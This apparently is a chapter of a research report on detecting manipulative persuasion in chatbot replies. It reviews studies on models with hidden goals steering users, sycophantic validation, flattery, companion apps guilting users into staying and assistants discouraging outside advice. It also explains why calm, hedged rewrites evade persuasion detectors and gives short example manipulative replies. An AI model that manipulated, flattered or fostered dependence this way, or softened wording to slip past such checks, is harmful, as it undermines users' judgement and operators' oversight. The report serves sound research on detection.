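The classifiers in the previous section relied heavily on charged words such as "shocking" and "lies", so they are likely to miss manipulation that a language model phrases calmly. How often they miss it depends partly on how models write by default and partly on how a persuasive text changes when someone asks a model to tone it down.

### How model prose differs from news prose

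In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models the openings of thousands of texts, from news and fiction to podcast transcripts, and asked them to continue in the same style. They then compared each continuation with the human text that came next. Four of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning they had been trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. These four used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at two to five times the human rate. They also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") as humans did.

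GPT-4o also used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did and "palpable" 95 times as often, while the tuned models used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often. Swearing was among the strongest signs of propaganda for an older classifier trained on news, but assistants hardly ever swear. "Palpable" is vivid without being partisan, and Jose and colleagues' loaded-language classifier already tended to flag vivid but harmless wording. Model prose may therefore contain fewer of the cues that signalled propaganda in news and more of those that cause false positives.

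Instruction tuning seems to cause much of the difference. The two Llama models without it stayed closer to human rates, and *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that untuned models generally match human styles better. Tuning may also explain a conflicting result. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that journalists used more participial modifiers than models did, but those models were untuned. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found more participial clauses and nominalisations in model output than in human writing, for almost every model and type of text, including news.

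In news, models are also vaguer than reporters. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared opening paragraphs from the New York Times with versions that models wrote from the same headline and first three words. Only 1% to 4% of the newer models' sentences had 15 words or fewer, compared with 32% of the reporters' sentences. The models used fewer names, measurements and attributions such as "critics said", and GPT-4o rarely quoted anyone. Some vagueness was unavoidable because the reporters knew the story and the models didn't. But older, untuned models supplied more specifics from the same material, presumably by inventing them.

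This vagueness could cause a detector to make errors, because some researchers treat it as a sign of propaganda. *Propaganda Forensics* compares the Storm-1516 articles with human-written articles from the French news group Ouest-France, and its markers of propaganda are vagueness, subjectivity and thin sourcing. A language model wrote the Storm-1516 articles, so part of any difference between the two sets may come from machine authorship. A detector that relied on these markers might flag an ordinary chatbot reply only because it named no sources.

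Hedging is less consistent than polish. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts as language models came into use, while assertive words held steady. This is consistent with models removing cautious wording, but the study did not establish which abstracts a model had edited. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while a partner argued for an assigned answer. When that answer was wrong, people accepted it 46% of the time from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% of the time from paid human persuaders. The researchers suggest that Claude may have been more persuasive because it expressed more conviction.

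The newest OpenAI models can hedge too much. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from scientific papers so that they would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs analysing results, GPT-6-astra's versions had 1.30 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals and 0.08 in Claude Opus 5.5's versions. When the models were asked only to polish the paragraphs, they all added almost none. Anyone using a detector therefore needs to know the model and the task before assuming that chatbot replies are hedged or unhedged.

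### Persuasion rewritten to be subtle

*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* introduces Persuaficial, the benchmark that most directly tests the charged-wording assumption. It contains about 65,000 persuasive texts in English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian. The researchers started with human-written passages that annotators had marked as persuasive. The English passages came from SemEval news articles, diplomats' posts on X, and ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. The passages in other languages came only from news.

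Four models (GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) then produced four versions of each passage. The same models also judged, zero-shot, whether each text contained persuasion. The second column gives the average change in F1 relative to the human originals, across all the English results. The third gives one judge's F1 on the news sample.

| Version | Average change in F1 | GPT-4.1 Mini's F1 on news |
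|---|---|---|
| Human original | | 0.740 |
| Paraphrase with the same level of persuasion | −0.67% | 0.701 |
| Rewrite with subtler persuasion | −20.42% | 0.403 |
| Rewrite with stronger persuasion | +5.33% | 0.815 |
| New persuasive text from a one-sentence neutral summary | +9.75% | 0.896 |

Judges found the last version, the "open-ended" one, the easiest to detect. The other languages showed the same pattern. GPT-4.1 Mini's F1 fell by 38% to 43% on subtle rewrites in all five.

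Models that are free to persuade however they like apparently overdo it. One of the articles that Jose and colleagues collected offered readers "a safe haven from the poisonous grasp of plastic". In a small corpus study, *Fakespeak in the Age of Large Language Models*, Alvestad, Põldvere and colleagues gave 19 human-written propaganda articles to ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek, Le Chat and Falcon and asked for more persuasive versions. Loaded language, appeals to authority and appeals to fear increased, while rarer techniques such as name-calling tended to disappear. Only one person annotated the 114 texts and the results are preliminary, so they are weak evidence by themselves, but they agree with what Jose and colleagues found for Llama.

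### What the judges missed

The lower F1 on subtle rewrites comes entirely from missed persuasion. In every condition, the researchers reused the same 500 human-written texts without persuasion, and each judge classified them only once. The number of false alarms therefore could not change. If TP is the number of persuasive texts a judge flags, FP is the number of false alarms, and there are 500 persuasive texts, then

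F1 = 2TP / (TP + FP + 500).

Suppose GPT-4.1 Mini raised 100 false alarms on the news sample. An F1 of 0.740 then means it caught about 352 of the 500 human-written persuasive texts (70% recall), and an F1 of 0.403 means it caught about 151 of the subtle rewrites (30% recall).

The published scores allow a better estimate than 100. GPT-4.1 Mini had exactly the same F1, 0.8969, on open-ended texts from three different models, which is what would happen if it had flagged all 500 texts from each. That score then requires 115 false alarms. The same calculation works for the other judges on the news sample:

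| Judge | Flagged texts without persuasion | Flagged human persuasion | Flagged subtle rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23% | 72% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 77% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 81% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 89% | 71% |

On human writing, all four judges flagged persuasive text 40 to 50 percentage points more often than clean text. For GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama, that gap shrank to less than ten points on subtle rewrites, so a flag from either one is very weak evidence of persuasion. Gemma and Gemini kept a gap of 25 to 30 points, but they also flagged between a third and a half of the clean texts. The researchers told the judges to answer "no" when unsure. A more lenient instruction might catch some of the missed persuasion, but it would also produce more false alarms. These models are also well over a year old, and stronger ones may do better.

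The posts from the ChangeMyView forum are much less informative. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 81% of the persuasive posts and 80% of the supposedly non-persuasive ones, so it could not tell them apart even before rewriting. People go to that forum to argue, so many of the "non-persuasive" posts probably contain persuasion too. Without the forum posts, the average loss on subtle rewrites would be about 25% instead of 20.42%.

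All the clean texts in the experiment were written by humans, so it can't show how often these judges would wrongly flag a harmless chatbot reply. This is a serious gap, because Jose and colleagues' detector did flag some neutral model-written articles. Still, machine wording alone doesn't seem to have made the judges more likely to flag a text. GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 66% of the paraphrased news passages, compared with 72% of the originals.

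The missing neutral texts are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to train a detector on this benchmark. Simple classifiers using only stylistic features could tell GPT-4.1 Mini's open-ended texts from human persuasion 97% to 98% of the time. A detector trained on model-written persuasion and human-written neutral text could therefore get an excellent score by learning whether a model or a human wrote each text.

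### How the wording changed

To find out what the models had changed, the researchers measured 196 linguistic features in 1,500 English originals and their rewrites. They reported each change as a paired Cohen's *d*. For each pair, they subtracted the feature's value in the original from its value in the rewrite, and then they divided the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences:

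*d* = average difference / standard deviation of the differences.

For example, if rewrites used "might" an average of 0.5 more times per 100 words, and the differences had a standard deviation of 1.1, *d* would be about 0.45. A high *d* means the change was large compared with how much it varied from pair to pair, so even a small change can have a high *d*.

GPT-4.1 Mini's subtle rewrites used "might" more often (*d* = 0.45) and "you" and other second-person pronouns less often (*d* = −0.45). A larger share of their words was in declarative sentences, as opposed to questions, commands and exclamations (*d* = 0.47). Gemma's rewrites changed in the same directions. Llama's also had more declarative sentences, but "might" was not among its twenty biggest changes. The published figures for Gemini match Gemma's to four decimal places for all twenty features, which is almost certainly a copying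 error, so the evidence covers only three models.

Neither "might" nor declarative sentences made the top twenty for any model's paraphrases, so the request for subtlety, rather than machine rewriting in general, seems to have caused both changes. Open-ended texts instead had many more commands (*d* = 0.60 to 1.25, depending on the model). A judge can easily recognise a command such as "Act now" as persuasion, whereas a calm statement containing "might" looks like information.

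### Did the subtle versions still persuade?

Perhaps the judges missed the subtle rewrites because they contained less persuasion. This is plausible because the definition of persuasion includes manipulative wording, such as loaded language, as one of its six groups of techniques. If a passage persuaded only through its loaded words, a calm rewrite may contain no persuasion, and "no" would be the correct answer. Liu and colleagues' finding about conviction also suggests that softer text may have less effect.

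To check whether the persuasion had survived, the researchers had two trained annotators read 400 of the models' English texts. Both agreed that 88.2% of the texts were faithful to their source, contained persuasion and followed the request, and that 97.7% met the persuasion-related criteria. The paper does not break this down by version, but if a quarter of the texts were subtle rewrites and every failure on the persuasion criteria was among them, about nine in ten subtle rewrites would still have passed. That is far more than the 31% that GPT-4.1 Mini flagged on the news sample.

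This makes it unlikely that most of the rewrites had become neutral, but it doesn't show that they were as persuasive as the originals. Annotators marked only whether persuasion was present, and a single technique was enough. They also knew what the model had been asked to produce, because they had to check each text against the request, and knowing this could have made them more likely to see persuasion. The paper doesn't include a blind comparison of how much each version changes readers' minds, which would settle the question.

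People also have trouble noticing subtle persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 17.9% of participants noticed bias and correctly named the promoted product when a shopping assistant was trying to persuade them. When the assistant also had instructions to conceal its intent, the share fell to 9.5%. These conversations had a commercial aim, so they are closer to the savings example than rewritten news is.

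### Honest hedges and softening hedges

"Might" is more common in subtle persuasion, but it is a poor warning sign because people also use it to express real uncertainty. A doctor who writes "this rash might be measles, and a blood test would tell us" is accurately reporting what they know. The savings assistant in the first section wrote that "it might be simplest to make the transfer tonight". Here "might" conveys no real doubt and makes pressure to act sound like a passing thought, which is harder to object to than an order.

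It helps to look at where a reply expresses doubt. The savings reply softens its case against outside advice with "can" and "some", and its call to act tonight with "might". It doesn't hedge on whether the fund will do well, which is what the user most needs to be unsure about. An honest version would say the fund could lose money and an adviser might recommend a cheaper one.

Counting hedging words cannot separate performed hesitancy from genuine uncertainty, since both use the same words. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that earlier computational work does not make this distinction. Liao and colleagues come closer by comparing each qualification with the evidence the model had, and they call it ungrounded if nothing in that evidence supports it.

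Even ungrounded hedges are usually harmless. Two PhD students checked 60 of them against the full scientific papers, and both judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. None of the hedges was promotional. An operator who added "might" to a detector's list of cues would probably flag a lot of needless caution, especially from a model like GPT-6-astra.

A language model that serves as a judge may have the opposite weakness and give hedged text too much credit. When Liao and colleagues had the qualifications removed from revised paragraphs, two AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points out of 10 and their soundness scores by 1.12. Some of that drop may reflect lost content, because scores fell most after the biggest cuts. Four human readers found heavily qualified paragraphs harder to read than merely polished ones. It is still unclear whether AI judges are also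 more lenient towards a hedged sales pitch.

The judge may do better if it sees more than the reply. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes initial tests in which model judges were generally good at spotting manipulation on factual questions, but only when they had the source documents behind the answer. For the savings reply, the relevant documents are the fund's fee schedule and the assistant's standing instructions, both of which the operator has and could give to the judge.

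## Persuasion techniques in ordinary helpful answers

Even a detector that found every persuasion technique in a reply, however softly worded, would be useful only if those techniques were a sign of manipulation. They often are in partisan news, but *Spontaneous Persuasion* found them in almost every chatbot reply it examined.

The researchers took ten popular posts from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. One question was why so many more people now have trouble with gluten when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years. A language model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting or arguing, and Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 or DeepSeek V3 played the assistant. The researchers prompted the assistant either just to write the next reply or to be persuasive.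 Combining the 40 questions, 15 styles, five models and two prompts gave 6,000 simulated conversations.

The researchers labelled the replies using a list of 40 persuasion techniques that another team had compiled to study how people persuade language models to break their rules. Unlike the news taxonomies, this list includes giving reasons and citing evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each reply with up to three techniques, and it also labelled 372 of the most upvoted human comments on the same Reddit posts.

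| Technique | Ordinary assistant replies | Assistant told to persuade | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 77.4% | 22.6% |
| Framing | 34.3% | 52.7% | 4.9% |
| Reflective thinking (prompting users to examine their own reasons) | 21.3% | 3.7% | 2.7% |

All but three of the 7,657 ordinary assistant replies contained at least one persuasion technique, compared with 63.4% of the Reddit comments. The techniques varied by topic. Encouragement appeared in 19.6% of assistant replies overall but in 53.1% of those about mental health, where a kind answer to someone who dreads the next day will usually include encouragement.

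The labels are rough. Two experts independently labelled 53 replies, and their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.85 when each label had equal weight but 0.60 when each technique had equal weight, so they disagreed more about the rarer techniques. Gemini's reported accuracy is the share of replies in which at least one of its labels matched an expert's, which happened in 52 of the 53. Only 58% of its individual labels matched at least one expert's. The finding that nearly every reply contains some technique is therefore more reliable than the rate for any particular technique. The gap between assistants and humans is also hard to interpret, because Gemini was less accurate on the Reddit comments and longer texts have more room for a technique.

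### What a flag is worth

A detector that flags everything has a precision equal to the base rate, so its flags tell the operator nothing new. Treating any technique as a warning would come very close to this. With a base rate of π, and even if the three unflagged replies in the audit were all clean, precision would be only

π × 7,657 / 7,654 ≈ 1.0004π.

Manipulative replies are probably rare. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rate 1.5 million real conversations with Claude and found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. This category includes confirming delusions and making things up, so it only partly overlaps with manipulation. If 0.076% of the audit's replies were manipulative, about six of the 7,654 flags would be correct. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential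 for some kind of distortion, but even at that base rate, 92% of the flags would be false alarms.

An operator might do better by looking at which techniques appear. The audit allows a rough test, because the assistant was instructed to persuade in half of the conversations. Suppose a reply is equally likely to come from either half. If it contains a logical appeal, the chance that the assistant had those instructions rises from 50% to 0.774 / (0.774 + 0.689), or 53%. Framing raises it to 61%. The most informative technique is reflective thinking, which lowers the chance to 15%, apparently because assistants instructed to persuade ask users what they think much less often.

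So the absence of a technique may be a better clue than its presence, though the evidence is thin. Gemini could list only three techniques per reply, so when it listed framing more often, it may have left out some instances of reflective thinking. An instruction to persuade also differs from an instruction to manipulate.

### The same evidence in two replies

Imagine that a customer asks a pharmacy's assistant whether the pharmacy's magnesium tablets would help with sleep. The assistant answers:

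> "In a trial of 120 adults, people who took magnesium fell asleep 17 minutes sooner on average."

Suppose an assistant recommends a tablet and cites one trial that found a benefit. If five other trials found about the same benefit, the reply is sound advice. If the other five found no benefit, and the assistant had all six in its search results but chose the one that would sell tablets, the reply is misleading. An annotator would mark an appeal to evidence in both cases. Any detector that reads only the reply must give both the same score, so it will be wrong about one of them.

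Explanations of manipulation often hide this problem by changing several things at once. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a summary of research at Google DeepMind, King (2026) contrasts a model that gives facts to support a good health decision with one that uses fear to push a bad decision. The two cases differ in technique, honesty and outcome, so readers can easily make the mistake of assuming that the technique is what matters. The magnesium example misleads with a fact, and fear may be appropriate when a doctor warns someone about chest pain.

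Giving the detector the evidence helps, but it will miss selective reporting if it checks only for misrepresentation. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a prosecutor tries to convince a juror of a defendant's guilt, and a model with the full set of evidence checks the arguments for misrepresentation. If a witness saw a man of similar build near the shop, the prosecutor can report the sighting accurately and argue that it points to the defendant, but claiming that the witness identified the defendant inside is misrepresentation. Both versions of the magnesium reply pass by that standard because they report their one trial correctly. To catch the selection, the model would also have to compare the reply with the other evidence.

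### Is the taxonomy too broad?

The obvious objection to the audit is that it counts reasoning as persuasion. One worked example in Gemini's instructions explains how nicotine patches gradually wean the body off nicotine and labels the explanation a logical appeal. Another labels "Yes, death due to smoking is tragically common" as confirmation bias. Every worked example contains at least one technique, which may have encouraged Gemini to find one in every reply. The researchers caution that a message containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive.

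This objection is right about the headline figure, which mostly shows that assistants give reasons and try to be encouraging. The figure is also a poor guide to how often a news-trained detector would raise false alarms, since such a detector would presumably flag far fewer replies.

A broad list also makes honest argument count as a warning sign. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares eight ways of testing how persuasive models are. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion, but in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. Models rarely refuse to argue rationally, but some refuse to manipulate, which explains much of the difference. An operator who chose the model that scored lowest on persuasion could therefore reject the one least inclined to manipulate.

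However, if reasons and evidence were removed from the list, no remaining item would flag the magnesium reply. Misleading statements that are technically true do seem to persuade people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), they appeared in 37% of the conversations in which a model was the persuader. The odds of successful persuasion were 1.58 times as high when such statements were present, after adjusting for other features of the conversation. Judges agreed least on this category, with a kappa of 0.36.

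The same study gives a reason not to exaggerate the problem. Human and model persuaders used misleading statements without also using false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. A good fact-checker would have had a false statement to catch in nearly all the conversations that contained a misleading one. This may not hold for a company's assistant, because the company has legal reasons to avoid lies and its assistant could rely more on leaving things out.

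A narrower list would reduce false alarms but miss more of this kind of influence, and neither list would distinguish a fair selection from an unfair one. An alternative is to drop technique labels and compare the reply with a record of the facts. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) did this in 1,350 simulated sales. The model playing the seller had a full product record, including known defects, and a scripted buyer asked five factual questions. A rule-based program checked each answer against the record and classified it as accurate, misleading or false. Product quality affected the combined share of misleading and false answers more than three times as strongly as did whether the prompt forbade or permitted manipulation.

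This approach suits the pharmacy, which could give the checker all six trials. It works much less well for a question about whether to leave a marriage, because nobody has a complete record of the relevant facts.

### Do more tactics change more minds?

Technique labels might still be useful if they predicted how much a conversation affects people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested this with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. They distinguish process harm, the wrong done by undermining someone's reasoning even if the manipulation fails, from outcome harm, when a person ends up with a belief or choice that is bad for them. They estimated process harm by counting manipulative cues and outcome harm by measuring changes in beliefs and behaviour.

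Participants rated their view of a policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100. Some then read one-sided information cards, while others had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of shifting their view in one direction. The model's prompt either instructed it to use specific manipulative cues or gave it only the goal and instructed it not to deceive or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants rated their view again and chose whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, so nobody suffered a real loss.

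The researchers listed eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, two kinds of induced doubt, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. A critic of the 40-technique taxonomy might prefer a narrow list like this. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where a model judge found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to use them and in 8.8% when it was not.

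Despite this difference, the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on policy views or behaviour. Both versions strengthened and reversed more views than the cards did. More than nine in ten replies from the version without manipulative instructions contained none of the eight cues, so a detector for those cues would have missed most of its replies even though it was changing people's minds. That version was still told to argue one side, which a model can do by choosing what to mention.

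In the other two domains, instructions to manipulate sometimes increased the chatbot's influence. More participants strengthened their existing views about investments, and more reversed their views about supplements. Cues can therefore be useful to a manipulator, but their number is a poor guide to their effect.

Participants whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's goal, while maligning others and casting doubt on the participant's surroundings were associated with more movement. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since Gemini may have appealed to fear because a participant was already resisting. Still, appeal to fear is one of the more common labels in the news corpora, and a detector that treated it as a measure of impact would have ranked these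 conversations as more persuasive when they were less so.

### Separating the tactic from its purpose

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy called PUPPET that separates two questions a single "manipulative" label combines. The first, identification, is whether an influence is manipulation. This depends on how well the influence hides its aim, whether it exploits emotional or cognitive weaknesses, and whether it targets the individual. The second, evaluation, is whether the influence is wrong. This depends on who benefits, how vulnerable the user is, whether the user can undo the decision, and how much power each side has.

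The taxonomy lists 17 tactics, including some familiar from news, such as fear, appeals to authority, bandwagon and flag-waving. To study their effects in everyday advice, the researchers had 1,035 people discuss questions such as "Should I start investing?" with GPT-4o. The model had a hidden harmful incentive in some conversations, such as pushing risky investments, and a hidden incentive meant to benefit the user in others. A control group talked to a version with no hidden incentive. The model drew on the same tactics with both kinds of incentive.

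This design shows why detecting a persuasion tactic is not enough to identify harm. Even a perfect tactic detector could flag a harmful conversation and a well-meant one equally often, yet a harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that participants moved towards the harmful belief. Whether it is acceptable to steer someone secretly for their own good is a separate moral question, and PUPPET is compatible with the view that it isn't.

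Shen and colleagues then ran prompts from four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or persuasion on all the conversations. They compared nine resulting scores with how much each participant's beliefs changed. Eight scores, including the one from the prompt for MentalManip, the film-dialogue dataset, had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The ninth, a simple rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. When they instead asked four models to predict each participant's final rating, the predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46.

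That comparison somewhat favors the predicting models. They were given the participant's initial rating, and someone who starts at 95 out of 100 has little room to move up. They also predicted the direction of the change, whereas the researchers compared the detection scores mainly with its size. Part of the predicting models' advantage may come from these differences rather than from better analysis of the conversation.

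The detection scores may also have failed because models label tactics badly. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tried to label PUPPET's tactics and incentives from the text of 100 replies. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other (kappa of 0.35 to 0.49), and a model's agreement with them was close to chance (0.01 to 0.11). Labels this unreliable would barely correlate with belief change even if the tactics strongly affected beliefs.

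Smith and colleagues therefore took the labels from the manipulative assistant's own plan, in which it stated its tactic and hidden incentive before each reply. They showed this information to about half of 488 participants. Those participants moved an average of 3.3 points towards the assistant's harmful goal, compared with 15.3 points for the rest. Accurate disclosure can evidently protect people, but the tactic names may have contributed little, because the same participants also saw the hidden incentive and a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. Every assistant in the experiment was manipulative, so it is unclear how much good advice people would reject if a detector attached the same warnings to honest replies.

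## Flattery, reassurance and encouraged dependence

Chatbot researchers have made their own lists of manipulative tactics. Comparing these lists with the news taxonomies shows which tactics a news-trained detector has a label for.

The standard list for news is the 23 techniques in *SemEval-2023 Task 3* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023). For chatbots, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists six dark patterns, or design tricks that steer users against their own intentions, and *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 manipulation strategies. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a test of how far models protect a user's self-image when they give personal advice. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) has 368 prompts in which users seek companionship, and labels replies by whether they deepen the attachment or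 keep a boundary. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) sorts the ways companion apps respond when a user says goodbye.

### Which chatbot tactics have a news label

| Fit | Tactic in a chatbot reply | Nearest news label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries over | False urgency | Appeal to time | Covers arguments that the time to act is now |
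| Carries over | Faked authority | Appeal to authority | Covers real and false authorities, including the speaker |
| Carries over | Evasive answers | Obfuscation | Covers deliberately vague answers |
| Carries over | Bluffing | Exaggeration or minimisation | Covers overstatement of any kind |
| Fits badly | Guilt at leaving | Appeal to fear | Names a different emotion |
| Fits badly | One-sided framing | False dilemma | Applies only if the text rules out other options |
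| Fits badly | Blaming the user's sensitivity | Casting doubt | Meant for discrediting someone to an audience |
| No label | Flattery of the user | None | Labels for praise cover only striking words |
| No label | Excessive validation | None | No label covers unearned agreement |
| No label | Claims of friendship | None | No label covers a bond between writer and reader |
| No label | Discouraging outside advice | None | Casting doubt applies only if the reply disparages the adviser |

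Even the labels that carry over are broader than the chatbot tactics. Yue and colleagues count urgency only if it is groundless, and appeals to authority only if the model invents or exaggerates the authority. The annotation guidelines by Piskorski and colleagues also apply the "appeal to authority" label when the expert is genuine, if the text relies on the expert's standing. The label would therefore cover both honest and dishonest uses, as in the magnesium example.

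The 23 techniques include appeals to fear but not to guilt, so they are a poor fit for chatbots that make users feel guilty about leaving. *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy used in the Shared Task* adds appeal to pity, whose definition mentions guilt but describes a substitute for evidence in an argument. That definition also fits poorly, because a companion chatbot that begs a user to stay isn't arguing for a conclusion.

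One-sided framing caused problems for annotators even in news. Some wanted to mark a passage as simplification because it left out relevant information, and Piskorski and colleagues had to explain that the simplification labels are for particular logical patterns. A reply that lists only a fund's advantages would get no label unless it also said, for instance, that there was no alternative.

It is less clear that flattery belongs in the last group. Name calling, loaded language and exaggeration can all be positive, so an annotator might mark "you're a financial genius" as one of these. But the label would describe the extravagant wording rather than the flattery, and "that's a thoughtful question" would probably get no label.

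On a fairly strict reading, four of CogManip's 15 strategies have a close counterpart among the 23 news labels. Three of those four (false urgency, faked authority and bluffing) were rare in the CogManip tests, averaging below 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. The three most common strategies were flattery or excessive empathy to win trust, pretending to share the user's goals, and posing as neutral. Each averaged above 3, and none has a close counterpart among the news labels.

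These scores come from 13,000 simulated conversations in which each of 13 models had a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. GPT-4o scored the conversations and was told that even "one extra empathetic sentence" could count if the model had planned it as a tactic. Its scores correlated with those of human annotators at only 0.46. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score for posing as neutral went up, so GPT-4o may have mistaken some real neutrality for a pose. The ranking is therefore a rough guide to how a model behaves when given a hidden goal, and provides little evidence about its ordinary replies.

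### Flattery and validation

People like to be thought well of, and they tend to trust the judgement of someone who admires theirs. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to remortgage their house to open a café, and it replies:

> "You've thought about this far more carefully than most owners do. You clearly have an instinct for the business, and I'd trust it over a spreadsheet."

The praise makes checking the figures feel unnecessary, and disagreeing with the assistant would mean giving up the compliment. Cheng and colleagues explain such replies using the sociological concept of face, the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. Positive face is the wish for approval, and negative face is the wish to be free from imposition. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, connects undue praise with positive face and a reluctance to correct users with negative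 face.

Estimates of how often models flatter depend on the definition. Kran and colleagues found sycophancy in 13% of replies, the lowest rate of their six categories. But they defined it as dishonesty that reinforces a user's existing beliefs, such as scepticism about climate change, so praise for the café owner's instinct might not count. Neither DarkBench nor CogManip measured how praise alone affects real people.

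There is better evidence on validation, which means telling users that their feelings or actions make sense. It becomes excessive when the user needed to hear something else as well:

> "It makes complete sense that you walked out of your brother's wedding. You were hurt, and you had every right to protect your peace."

The user's hurt may be real, but the reply moves from accepting the feeling to approving the action without mentioning the brother's side of the story.

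Cheng and colleagues gave eight models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had also answered. GPT-4o labelled every answer, and its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators at least 83% of the time.

| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 76% | 22% |
| Indirect language, such as hedged suggestions | 87% | 20% |
| Suggesting only ways to cope or think differently | 53% | 17% |
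| Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 90% | 60% |

The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the top comment said yes, the models still sided with the writer 42% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 18% to 65%. One writer had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins. GPT-4o called the intention "commendable", while the top commenter pointed out that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home.

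In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair it than those who used a less agreeable model. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again. An exploratory analysis suggests one reason is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and discussed that person's perspective less often. If so, much of the harm comes from what the replies leave out.

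### Friendship and difficult goodbyes

People often apply social rules to computers without meaning to. If a chatbot seems like a friend, users may feel that they owe it patience, loyalty and a polite goodbye. A companion app could encourage this with:

> "Talking with you is honestly the best part of my day. I don't think anyone else gets our jokes."

DarkBench's user retention category covers attempts to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. It applied to 77% of replies on average, from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. These rates are high partly because the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke the behaviour. All 14 models are also now old. The INTIMA prompts invite closeness too. In tests by Kaffee and colleagues, replies from all four models encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries.

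De Freitas and colleagues studied how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatting briefly with an app before sending a goodbye, 200 times for each of six apps. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, followed by emotional neglect, in which the chatbot implies that being left will hurt it.

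The researchers had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. All five kept people talking longer. Of 250 participants who kept talking after a manipulative reply, 75% said again that they wanted to leave and 43% were being polite. One reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough."

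The replies that seemed designed to cause guilt did not appear to work through guilt. The researchers' analysis suggested that they worked through curiosity and anger instead, with some people staying just long enough to object. Guilt may matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year, but a 15-minute chat with an unfamiliar one cannot test that.

### Steering users away from other people

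An assistant can also make itself the only place a user goes for help. Imagine that someone wonders whether to show a new employment contract to their union representative:

> "You could, but you'd have to explain everything from the beginning. I already know how you think, so let's work through it here."

Without criticizing the representative, the reply makes asking for a second opinion sound like a chore, and the user loses the help of the person most likely to notice a bad clause. If this happens often, the user may also become less confident about making decisions without the assistant.

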